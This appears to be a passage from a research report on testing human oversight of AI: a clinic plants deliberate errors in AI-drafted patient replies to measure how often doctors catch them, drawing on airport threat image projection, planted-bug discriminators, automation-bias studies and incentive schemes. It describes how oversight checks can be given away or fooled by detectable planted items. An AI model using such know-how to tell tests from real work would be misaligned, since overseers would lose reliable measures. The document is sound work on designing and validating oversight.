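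All this assumes that a projected gun looks like a real gun in a bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, first asked nine screeners what gave the projections away. Five mentioned poor positioning, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at 45 degrees in a neatly packed case. Four said some images had no technical fault but showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The researchers also asked about clues outside the image, such as a computer noise or a short delay, but nobody had noticed any.

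They then had 51 other screeners rate 600 projected images from the airport where they worked, with at least 12 screeners rating each image. On average ratings, 24% of the images had a visible artefact, 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, and 34% had at least one of these faults. For weapons projected onto loose items in a tray, the share with a fault was 65%. For weapons projected into bags, it was 8%. (These two figures don't quite fit the total. The paper puts 58% of the images in trays, which would make the overall share about 41%. The researchers had included extra images that screeners had missed, and may have corrected only some of the figures for this.)

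How large the problem appears also depends on what screeners are asked. When they first judged whether images looked artificial in general, they said yes for only 14%. They found more faults when given a list to check. Screeners at work have no such list, but they get feedback after every projection, which is a good way to learn what projections look like.

The ratings cover only what screeners consciously notice, and few screeners have seen a real bomb on an X-ray to compare with. Realistic images can also look odd. Some screeners thought certain projected weapons were strangely large, but the real weapons, such as machine guns, were that large. The clinic should likewise keep a strange error if its model really makes it.

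Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more weapon images into bags, where overlapping objects hide a poor fit, but still projecting some into trays so that screeners keep checking them. Similarly, if the clinic found that planted errors stood out in two-line replies and put them only in long ones, doctors could learn to skim the short replies.

Some airports avoid poor fits by showing a pre-recorded image of a whole bag with the weapon already in it. Staff can inspect each image in advance, but the method works only where the screener can't see the real bag. The clinic has a similar choice. It can invent a patient and check the message and draft together beforehand, but the doctor may look for the patient's history and find none. Or it can edit a draft for a real patient, whose record is genuine, but the edit may fit badly.

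### Do the scores still mean anything?

If a third of projections look unrealistic, a screener's hit rate might reflect skill at spotting projections more than weapons. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) checked this against covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through security. The data included about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests.

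Screeners with better hit rates on projections also did better in the covert tests. A screener whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests on average, so one with a hit rate one standard deviation above average would pass roughly 85%. Earlier evidence was mixed. In 2017, Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

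But the hit rate was higher for projections than for real items, so a screener who catches 90% of projections probably catches fewer than 90% of real weapons. Buser and colleagues suggest that unrealistic projections may be one reason. Another could be that the airport's staff chose how hard to make the covert tests.

The hit rate on projections also rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled or begun to recognise the pictures, since the airport drew on about 1,000 images for each type of machine and had to replace only a tenth of them each year. The data can't separate the two explanations. The rise made the scores less useful for comparing screeners, because more screeners had nearly perfect results. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between screeners. Reaching that level took 93 projections per screener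 in the first six months and 189 in the last six.

The clinic's test could therefore rank its doctors correctly and still overestimate how many errors they catch. Reusing a draft also gives away the planted error, because a doctor who has seen the ibuprofen draft once will recognise it the second time, however natural its wording.

### Blind sorting by people

The most direct way to look for features that give planted errors away is to mix them with natural errors, remove anything that shows their source, and ask people to sort them. Every item should contain an error, and the sorters should know what it is. Otherwise they will spend their time looking for errors, and may call an item planted just because they found one.

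Keramati and colleagues did something close to this with their 401 faulty Java programs. As described earlier, two of the researchers judged 164 of the model's 196 programs, or 83.7%, to be students' work. That sounds like a strong result, but it is only half of what one needs to know. The paper doesn't report how often they judged the 205 real student programs to be students' work, and the meaning of the 83.7% depends on this:

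| Real student programs judged to be students' work (hypothetical) | Correct judgements overall | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | The model's programs seemed more like students' work than the real ones |
| 84% | 51% | The sorters couldn't tell them apart |
| 100% | 59% | The sorters recognised some of the model's programs |

The clinic should report both rates, for the same reason that it reports a false-alarm rate beside the catch rate.

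The first row is plausible. The sorters also rated how authentic each error seemed, from 1 to 5, and the model's errors averaged 4.27 against 3.78 for the real ones. Keramati and colleagues explain that the model produced one clean, textbook mistake per program, as instructed, while students often made several mistakes at once or chose an approach that could never have worked. The rating scale favoured errors that looked like a single, identifiable misconception, so the model's errors scored higher.

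Planted errors in the clinic could be too tidy in the same way. A natural draft may be slightly too long, skip a question and include an irrelevant detail. If every planted draft is excellent apart from one dangerous sentence, none will look suspicious on its own, but a doctor who sees many of them could learn to distrust very good drafts. The clinic should therefore plant errors in ordinary drafts and leave their harmless flaws in place. It should also show the sorters 20 planted and 20 natural errors as two unlabelled batches, because they can only notice sameness by reading several drafts together.

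Blind sorting, like the airport ratings, may miss patterns that reviewers pick up over a year, because the sorters see the material for only one afternoon. Reviewers are especially likely to learn these patterns if they find out after each test that it was a test. The clinic can partly make up for the sorters' inexperience by giving them 20 labelled examples to study first.

### Discriminators

A discriminator is a classifier that does the same sorting. The clinic trains it on some planted and some unplanted drafts, then tests it on drafts it hasn't seen. If planted drafts differ consistently from unplanted ones, the classifier can learn the difference and do better than chance. If it can't beat chance, either there is no consistent difference or the classifier isn't good enough to find it.

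McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators of several sizes to distinguish code their contractors had tampered with from good code. To make the discriminators as accurate as possible, they added examples of good and bad code from other sources. Small models still struggled, but accuracy improved steadily with size, so a larger model may find differences that a small one misses.

In the 10% of cases where the researchers' largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, AI critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. So code can look untampered to a discriminator even when its bug is fairly easy to find, which means the clinic can't use a discriminator to judge how hard an error is to catch. A discriminator can also miss something that another method finds in the same text, and McAleese and colleagues concluded that training one was not enough to extract all of the model's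 knowledge.

This design has a further problem for anyone looking for tells. All the tampered code had bugs and the comparison code was good, so a discriminator could succeed just by finding the bugs. A high score would then show that the errors were wrong, which the tester already knew. The clinic can avoid this by making sure that the two groups don't differ in correctness:

- **Planted errors against natural errors.** Both groups are wrong, so the discriminator has to use something else. The two groups should contain the same types of error, or it will learn the types.
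- **Harmlessly edited drafts against untouched ones.** The clinic puts sound drafts through the same editing process, but asks for a harmless change instead of an error. Both groups are then sound, and only traces of the editing can separate them.

It also helps to run the discriminator without the evidence that exposes the error. Without the medication list, it can't detect that the advice in the ibuprofen draft is wrong. If it still classifies the draft as planted, it is probably relying on the wording, or on the fact that too many planted drafts mention ibuprofen.

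### What an accuracy near 50% means

Suppose the clinic tests a discriminator on 40 planted and 40 natural errors, and it classifies 44 of the 80 correctly, or 55% (made-up figures). That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but 80 drafts are too few to show that the planted errors look like real ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 65%, so the discriminator could be guessing, or it could be detecting a fairly strong difference between planted and natural errors.

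Even a true accuracy of 55% could hide a serious problem. Suppose four of the 40 planted drafts contain the word "definitely", none of the natural ones do, and the other drafts are impossible to tell apart. A discriminator that calls those four planted and everything else natural will get 4 + 40 = 44 right. In general, if a share g of the planted drafts has a perfect giveaway and the rest have none:

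accuracy = 50% + g/2

An accuracy of 55% can therefore mean that all the planted drafts look slightly unusual, in ways a doctor would probably never notice, or that one in ten is obviously planted. The clinic can find out which by reading the drafts that the discriminator rated most likely to be planted. If they share a word or a layout, the clinic should rewrite them and train a new discriminator, which may find another difference.

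The clinic needs more drafts to narrow the interval. With 800 instead of 80, an accuracy of 55% has an interval of about 52% to 58%, which rules out chance. The clinic is unlikely to have 400 planted errors, but a model can make 400 harmless edits in an afternoon. These edits don't need to be checked as carefully as planted errors, because a few accidental mistakes among 400 would hardly affect the result.

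Two technical mistakes can make the accuracy meaningless. If the two groups differ in size, a discriminator can score well by always choosing the larger one. If the original of a draft is in the training set while its edited version is in the test set, the discriminator may learn to recognise particular drafts. The clinic should keep both versions in the same set.

Software may accurately separate planted errors from real ones even when people can't, because it can pick up small differences in word frequency that no doctor would see. If its accuracy is high, the clinic should look for the difference it is using, then use blind sorting to check whether people notice it too.

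### Comparing the whole set

Each planted error can look natural while the set as a whole doesn't. The clinic may want a number for how far the mix of planted errors is from the natural mix. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Liu and colleagues used to evaluate their generator of errors in data tables. If P(i) is the share of natural errors that belong to type i, Q(i) is the share of planted errors of that type, and M(i) is the average of the two, then:

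JSD = ½ Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂(Q(i)/M(i))

With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no type in common. A type with a share of zero in one mix adds nothing to that mix's sum.

For example, suppose half of the natural errors are omissions and half are falsehoods, but all the planted ones are falsehoods:

| | Omissions | Falsehoods |
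|---|---|---|
| Natural (P) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Planted (Q) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Average (M) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The sum for the natural errors is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75), or 0.21. The sum for the planted errors is log₂(1/0.75), or 0.42. The divergence is the average of the two, about 0.31. If the clinic replaced some of the falsehoods so that 40% of the planted errors were omissions, the divergence would fall to 0.007.

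In the Java programs, faulty conditions, such as a wrong test in an "if" statement, made up 46.4% of the model's errors and 24.9% of the students'. Boundary errors, such as stopping a count one too early, made up 21.9% of the model's errors and 12.2% of the students'. The "other" category, for errors that fitted no single type, held only 7.1% of the model's errors, compared with 28.3% of the students'. Over all eight types, the divergence between the model's errors and the students' is about 0.13.

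Chance alone can produce a divergence above zero. Two samples of 200 errors drawn from the same mix of eight types would typically differ by about 0.01, so 0.13 is a real difference. With only 40 errors in each sample, they would typically differ by about 0.06, so the clinic should use fewer, broader types.

A divergence can also be deliberate. The clinic's stratified test includes extra dangerous errors, so it has a divergence of about 0.09 from the log of natural errors. For this test, the clinic should compare the mix of types within each level of severity. The divergence also depends entirely on the list of types. If "wrong drug advice" is one type, a set can match the natural mix perfectly even if every example of that type involves ibuprofen.

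### Coverage

Coverage is the share of natural errors that the planting method can reproduce. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, the multiplication study described earlier, counted a natural error as covered if at least one of 10,000 artificial errors matched it exactly. For the three models tested, coverage was 95.3%, 96.0% and 99.0%.

Coverage is a lenient measure with 10,000 attempts, because an error that the program produces only three times in 10,000 on average still has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The researchers therefore also estimated how likely the program was to produce each natural mistake. The program gave the exact mistake a probability of more than 15% in about 70% of cases for one model, Qwen2.5, and in about 30% for another, gemma-3.

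The clinic can't expect sentences to match exactly, but two doctors can decide whether two drafts contain the same mistake. If the clinic has 50 natural errors and its generator makes a recognisable version of 35 of them, coverage is 70%. Knowing which 15 are missing is probably more useful than the percentage, because the clinic has to take those errors from its logs or ask an expert to write them.

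Coverage can't detect planted errors that no real model would make, so the clinic should also find the closest natural error to each planted one. Keramati and colleagues did this with their Java programs, counting how many edits it would take to turn the structure of each generated program into that of the most similar student program. The average was 16 to 25 edits for Claude Sonnet 4, depending on the prompt, and 81 to 101 for GPT-5. However, a generator that made the same common student mistake every time would score very well on this measure despite having terrible coverage.

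### Whose errors should the test resemble?

All these comparisons need a set of real errors, and it matters whether people or models made them. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 224 mathematics exam answers by high-school students with 224 answers by language models to the same 14 problems. The models were told to answer as a high-school student but were not asked to make mistakes, so their errors were natural ones. Expert markers scored both sets using the same procedure.

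To compare the errors, the researchers used an embedding, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The average distance from an error to its nearest neighbours was 0.176 for the students and 0.114 for the models, so the models' errors were more alike than the students'.

Some of this clustering came from the choice of models, several of which were from the Qwen family. The models' distances were 35% smaller than the students' in the full set but only 15% smaller without the Qwen models. With a different embedding, the figures were 29% and 9%. The models clustered more than the students in every comparison, but the gap between people and a varied group of models may be modest.

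All four AI judges also marked the models' answers more accurately than the students'. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave exactly the same mark as the experts for 67.6% of the models' answers and 37.7% of the students'. Untidy writing doesn't seem to be the main reason. When Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 student answers that a judge had badly mismarked, using a textbook style without changing the reasoning, the judge was still at least two marks off on 89% of them. Nobody knows whether human reviewers have a similar gap, but if they do, a test made of human-like errors could misrepresent how well they check AI work.

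The planted errors in a test of AI oversight should therefore resemble the natural errors of the AI system under review. Keramati and colleagues were simulating students, so they had good reason to want errors as messy and varied as students' own. The clinic's doctors, however, review a model's drafts. If that model keeps making the same few mistakes, a realistic test will repeat them too, and adding variety for its own sake would make the test less realistic.

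The planted errors have to cluster in the same places as the natural ones, though. If the clinic's model mostly leaves out questions it should ask, and the clinic's error generator mostly produces drug-interaction errors, both sets will be tightly clustered but have little in common. Checking coverage would reveal this mismatch, but comparing how varied the two sets are would not. Errors written by doctors are more likely to reflect how doctors go wrong than how the model does, but the clinic may still need them to represent dangerous errors its model has rarely or never produced.

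### When a good match isn't enough

Even well-matched planted errors may not test the same skill as natural ones. The multiplication study tried to teach small language models to correct themselves. A program inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of the worked solutions used for training, and followed each with an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The study then tested whether the trained models noticed new errors from the same program and natural errors made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

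| Model and task | Noticed inserted errors | Noticed natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, small Sudoku puzzles | 94% | 8% |

The models often failed to fix errors they had detected. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the inserted errors but only 40% of the natural ones, and it sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated it. The training improved overall accuracy on multiplication by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku, two of the three models gained about ten points and the third did not improve.

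The Sudoku result is the most striking, but the researchers reported coverage only for multiplication, so the Sudoku errors may have been a poor match for natural ones. A poor match is a less likely explanation for gemma-3's result on multiplication, because the inserted errors covered 99% of its natural ones. The researchers' explanation is that natural errors depend on their context. Their program put errors at random steps, whereas a model makes errors at the steps where it assigns the wrong answer the highest probability, which are also where it is least likely to detect them.

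The drop may be much smaller for people, since a doctor reviewing the draft didn't write it and doesn't necessarily share the model's blind spots. But context could affect doctors too. A model might recommend ibuprofen mainly when a long message mentions warfarin once, in passing, and a doctor could also miss that mention. If an editor inserts the same advice into a reply to a short, clear message, the test has the same error but lacks the context that makes it hard to catch.

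The clinic can test for this by including natural and planted errors of the same type and severity in its pilot and comparing the catch rates. If doctors catch 75% of the planted errors and 50% of the natural ones, the planted errors are a poor substitute, even if they passed every other check. The natural errors should come from an audit or from repeated sampling of the model, because the errors in the correction log are easier to catch and could hide the difference. The clinic should also ask the doctors after the pilot which drafts they thought were tests, and why.

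## Placing the errors in reviewers' work and reading the catch rate

Once a pilot has shown which errors to keep, the clinic has to decide how often to plant them, where to put them in the queue and how to stop them from reaching patients. Frequency and order affect the catch rate, because people may check less carefully when mistakes are rare or when the AI has just been right many times in a row.

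### How often to plant an error

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets became rarer and nothing else changed. It attributes the rise mainly to a higher threshold for reporting a target. People who rarely see a target want stronger evidence before reporting one, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms.

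The doctor in the first section caught 80% of planted errors and rejected 10% of correct drafts in a batch where a tenth of the drafts were wrong. In ordinary work, only about 1% are wrong. If the doctor's sensitivity stays at 2.12 but a stricter threshold for rejecting drafts cuts the false-alarm rate to 3%, z(catch rate) is 2.12 − 1.88, or 0.24, and the catch rate falls to about 59%, so the clinic would have measured 80% only because it planted so many errors.

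Planted items can also change how people handle the rest of their work. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on an app where people compete to label medical images. The 290 participants had to identify blasts, a cancerous type of white blood cell. They got feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. The rest were ordinary work, and 20% of them showed blasts. When 20% of the feedback images also showed blasts, participants missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the ordinary images and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the other cells. When the researchers raised the share in the feedback images to 50%, participants missed fewer blasts in the ordinary images but wrongly flagged more of the other cells, even though 20% of those images still showed blasts.

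In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a T and were followed by feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often that target appeared in the extra trials, which is another reason for the clinic to vary the errors it plants.

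So planting errors can improve checking as well as measure it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) explain in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that airports use threat image projection partly for this reason. If the clinic plants errors permanently, the catch rate describes the checking its patients get. If it plants errors for a month and then stops, doctors may become less vigilant again, and the measured rate would then overstate how many errors they catch in the following months.

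Researchers disagree about whether the extra catches come with more false alarms. False alarms rose in Epping and colleagues' experiment, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets had the same effect. But in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, false alarms stayed below 2.2% with or without the extra trials. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer an explanation based more on attention than on thresholds. The clinic should therefore compare false-alarm rates as well as catch rates whenever it changes how often it plants errors.

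The low-prevalence effect could also be weaker in an inbox. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from people looking at images, not reading advice. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they were right. Doctors seldom find out whether a draft they approved was sound.

The clinic has to balance realism against the time the test takes. The table assumes that 10 in every 1,000 drafts are already wrong and that a doctor reviews 50 drafts in an afternoon:

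| Planting rate | Wrong drafts per 1,000, natural and planted | Afternoons for one doctor to see 30 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 600 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 in 10 | About 110 | 6 |

Hunter and colleagues imagine a rate of one in 1,000, which would barely change the doctor's work but would take years to produce a useful score for one doctor. One in 100 is a reasonable compromise, since wrong drafts would still be rare. At one in 10, the doctor might stop using the drafts. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people made diagrams with an AI that was wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less.

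### Why vigilance costs more as the AI improves

A better AI makes fewer errors, so reviewers have less reason to look for them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. An organisation has to pay reviewers more to check the AI as its errors become rarer. The organisation may even prefer a less reliable AI because that keeps its staff engaged.

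Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose careful checking costs the doctor £2 worth of effort per draft and catches 90% of errors, while approving a draft unread costs nothing and catches none. If the AI is wrong with probability p and the clinic pays R for each correct reply, checking raises the doctor's expected pay by 0.9 × p × R. A doctor who cares only about money will check if:

0.9 × p × R ≥ £2

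If 1% of drafts are wrong, R has to be at least £222 per reply. If 0.1% are wrong, it has to be £2,222.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that more complicated payment rules don't solve the problem. If pay depends only on whether the submitted work is correct, it has to rise without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Their solution is to plant errors at a known rate, ρ, and pay a bonus, b, for each one the reviewer corrects. The doctor will now check if:

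0.9 × ρ × b ≥ £2

The AI's own error rate no longer matters. Planting errors effectively makes the AI less reliable for the reviewer without making it less reliable for the patient. If the clinic plants an error in 1% of drafts, the bonus still has to be £222, but the clinic pays it only when the doctor corrects a planted error, which happens about nine times in 1,000 drafts. The average cost is £2 per draft instead of about £222.

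The theory leaves out false alarms and reasons to check other than money, both of which matter in a clinic. It assumes that checking never turns a correct output into a wrong one, whereas a doctor who earned £222 for each planted error might start rewriting sound drafts in the hope of finding more. The clinic would then have to count false alarms against the bonus. Professional duties and the risk of being sued also give doctors reason to check. Wharton argues that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, but Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated workers, so it is unclear how much real reviewers would respond to a bonus.

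### What reviewers see first

A reviewer who has just seen a run of good advice may be readier to accept bad advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps decide what should happen to the patient next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The radiologists chose the right category this often:

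| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists read between two and three correctly on average, and the very experienced ones read between five and six correctly. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

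Everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order mattered. As in the first Pakistani trial, the gap also includes the effect of losing good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats findings from simulated reading experiments like this one as a signal that needs further testing.

Still, starting with correct suggestions is more realistic than starting with a wrong one. The clinic's doctors will have seen hundreds of sound drafts before the test begins. If the second draft in a practice session contains a glaring mistake, they will probably read the rest more suspiciously than they normally would. A session outside the real inbox should begin with sound drafts, and their number should vary so that doctors can't guess when the errors will start.

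Trust in the AI may also affect how hard people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another study, in which the median share of cancers readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. Eye-tracking showed that readers also paid less visual attention to those cases.

In the live queue, the clinic should choose at random which drafts get a planted error. If it plants exactly one every afternoon, a doctor who catches it at two o'clock knows there won't be another that day. Yin and colleagues avoid this by deciding at random, separately for each task, whether to plant an error, so catching one doesn't make another less likely. With a 1% chance per draft, about 60% of afternoons with 50 drafts will have no planted error, 31% will have one and 9% will have more.

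Feedback also creates an order effect, because a doctor who has just learned that they nearly sent a dangerous reply will probably read the next few drafts more closely. The clinic should record how many drafts each doctor has reviewed since their last feedback. If the catch rate is 80% soon after feedback and 50% a few weeks later, 50% is the better estimate for routine checking.

### Keeping wrong drafts away from patients

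Live tests are more realistic, but a wrong draft could reach a patient. Hunter and colleagues say the right balance depends on how confident testers are that they can stop the drill before it does serious harm. They advise less confidence when people work under time pressure, decisions are open-ended or irreversible, or few other safeguards exist. For some work, such as nuclear command and control, they rule out live drills and would use only a separate training environment.

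They consider the risk of testing doctors' emails relatively low, because most messages aren't urgent and the system can block all sending during a drill. The clinic could limit the delay by blocking only the reply that contains the planted error:

1. The software marks the draft as a test in a place the doctor can't see.
2. When the doctor presses "send", the software holds the reply, even if the doctor has corrected it, and saves a copy for scoring.
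3. It tells the doctor that the draft was a test, explains the error and shows the original sound draft.
4. The doctor sends a proper reply.
5. If nobody has opened the draft within a set time, such as two hours, the software replaces it with the sound version.

The clinic also has to keep the error from reaching the patient in other ways. A doctor who accepts the ibuprofen advice might add ibuprofen to the patient's prescription before pressing "send", or a nurse might read the draft and phone the patient. The explanation should appear as soon as the doctor tries to act on the draft in any part of the system, and only the doctor being tested should be able to see the draft.

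The risk assessment should allow for software failures. Suppose the clinic plants 400 errors a year, its doctors miss 40% of them, and the software fails to block one in 1,000 of those missed (made-up figures). On average, 400 × 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.16 planted errors a year will reach a patient, or about one every six years. That may be acceptable for a reply that omits advice to rest, but not for one that could cause serious bleeding. The clinic could test its most dangerous errors on copies of old messages in a separate system and plant only milder ones in the live inbox.

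Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager could secretly schedule drills so that they don't coincide with emergencies, or that doctors could suspend drills when the risk seems too high. The clinic should record every suspension, because if doctors suspend drills whenever they are busy, the drills will measure only their checking on quiet days, when they probably make fewer mistakes.

After each drill, somebody has to confirm that the wrong advice wasn't used and correct any harm if it was. Hunter and colleagues also recommend a debriefing, because a doctor who becomes too sceptical may reject good drafts, and one who resents the drills may switch to an online AI tool that the clinic doesn't monitor. The debriefing should explain that the clinic made the AI worse on purpose. Otherwise, a doctor who sees one planted error for every natural one may conclude that the system is wrong twice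 as often as it really is.

Hunter and colleagues propose first giving a doctor who misses errors a simple warning, then a training course only if the problem continues. If many doctors miss the same errors, the organisation should look for a fault in how it arranges the work. It could add safeguards, or stop using the AI if it often makes dangerous mistakes that nobody notices. At the clinic, moving the medication list next to the draft might prevent more harm than sending every doctor on a course.

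### Telling reviewers about the test

A planted error deceives the reviewer, at least for a few minutes, and testers differ in how much they disclose beforehand. In *EduPanel*, where experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, the researchers warned participants that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its ratings, but didn't say that they had altered some scores. Yin and colleagues' scheme requires telling workers the share of planted errors and the bonus in advance, and withholding only which tasks contain the errors.

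In a workplace, announcing the programme but not the individual tests is easier to defend than keeping the whole programme secret. Employees can't meaningfully agree to something they don't know about, and a doctor who discovers a secret programme may stop trusting both the drafts and the managers. Hunter and colleagues warn that even known drills can make staff anxious, because someone may try to trick them at any moment, and recommend monitoring mental health and morale.

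An announcement will probably make doctors more careful, at least at first. This is a problem for a one-off measurement, but a benefit if the clinic plans to keep planting errors. Dratsch told RSNA that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. The clinic could announce the programme several weeks before planting any errors, to let the initial effect fade.

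Whether participation should be voluntary is a harder question, because the most careful doctors may be the first to volunteer, and their results would overstate the catch rate for the whole clinic. If participation is compulsory, doctors should at least know beforehand who will see their scores, how long the clinic will keep them and whether the scores can affect anyone's job. Yin and colleagues similarly call for fair wages, transparent policies and respect for workers' autonomy.

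A live test also affects patients, because it uses their records and can delay replies to their messages. The clinic could mention in its general information about the portal that it tests its reviewers, and it could exclude any message that might be urgent from the test.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

*EduPanel* shows why the definition of a catch matters. Twelve experts first rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities without AI. They then saw the AI's scores, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had altered 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points, but excluded eight from the results as invalid test items. They counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch.

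The experts caught 44% of the 26 remaining planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct scores. Their sensitivity was therefore:

d' = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

The experts also tended to give planted errors lower agreement ratings than correct scores. When one rating of each kind is picked at random, the planted error has the lower rating 77% of the time. This is close to the roughly 79% that the two bell curves from signal detection theory predict for a d' of 1.13. The experts caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

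The experts rarely changed their own ratings, however. They revised 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. The paper concludes that experts often recognise a bad output without revising their judgement. An expert who thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to keep the rating they already had, so this isn't necessarily a failure.

The same behaviour would be dangerous in the clinic, because the doctor starts from the AI's draft and the patient gets the wrong advice if the doctor doesn't change it. If the clinic asked doctors to rate each draft and counted a low rating as a catch, it would credit a doctor who disliked the ibuprofen advice but sent it anyway. The main catch rate should depend on what the doctor would have sent. The clinic can record doubts separately, since a doctor who notices errors but doesn't fix them needs different help from one who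 never notices them.

The experts' 44% also comes from an unusual setting. More than a quarter of the scores they saw were altered, so the low-prevalence effect was unlikely to appear. They had made their own judgements first, which probably helped them notice when the AI was wrong.

### How much a small test can show

Suppose a doctor catches 18 of 30 planted errors, or 60%. Another 30 errors of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different result, so the clinic should report a confidence interval along with the percentage. The Wilson interval works well for small tests:

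centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 30, the centre is 0.589 and the margin is 0.165, so the interval runs from about 42% to 75%. The doctor might therefore miss anywhere from about 25% to 58% of errors like these.

A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives similar results in the middle of the range but fails near 0% and 100%. If the doctor catches all 30 errors, this formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies that the doctor never misses an error. The Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%.

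More errors narrow the interval slowly:

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval | Drafts needed at one planted error per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31–83% | 1,000 |
| 30 | 18 | 42–75% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 60 | 50–69% | 10,000 |
| 400 | 240 | 55–65% | 40,000 |

Ten doctors working 20 afternoons each could review 10,000 drafts between them. That would give the clinic a fairly good estimate of their average catch rate, though the true interval would be wider than the table shows if some doctors are much better than others. The clinic would learn very little about any one doctor, who would have seen only about ten planted errors.

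Comparisons between doctors are even less certain. If one catches 18 of 30 errors and another catches 23 of 30, the difference is 17 percentage points, but the 95% interval is about −6 to 40. The second doctor could be much better or slightly worse. A clinic that disciplined the first doctor on this evidence might be punishing them for bad luck. This is a strong reason to use individual scores for feedback and not for decisions about pay or dismissal.

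### Adjusting for the natural mix

If a test doesn't follow the natural mix of errors, the clinic has to weight the results, as with the stratified test described earlier. Suppose the clinic plants 15 omissions and 15 wrong numbers, and a doctor catches 20% of the omissions and 80% of the wrong numbers (made-up figures). The overall catch rate is 50%. If 70% of the AI's natural errors are omissions and 30% are wrong numbers, the clinic should weight the two rates accordingly:

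0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 80% = 38%

The adjusted rate is each type's natural share multiplied by its catch rate, summed over all types. The difference matters to patients because, with ten natural errors in every 1,000 drafts, reviewers would miss five at a catch rate of 50% and about six at 38%.

The natural shares are estimates too. If omissions make up anywhere from 60% to 80% of natural errors, the adjusted rate could be anywhere from 44% down to 32%. The test also had only 15 errors of each type, so chance alone gives the 38% a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 53%.

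Real doctors' catch rates may not differ this much between error types. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study of patient messages caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. If they caught 25% of omissions and 33% of objective errors, the overall catch rate would be 29% for an even mix and about 27% for a mix with 70% omissions. That study had only four erroneous drafts, too few to settle whether the rates differ, but it suggests that the clinic should measure the difference before assuming that omissions are harder for its own doctors to catch.

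Weighting corrects only for the error types the clinic has defined. If its planted omissions are easier to notice than the AI's natural ones, the adjusted catch rate will still be too high. Weighting also can't correct for doctors paying more attention because they know the clinic plants errors.

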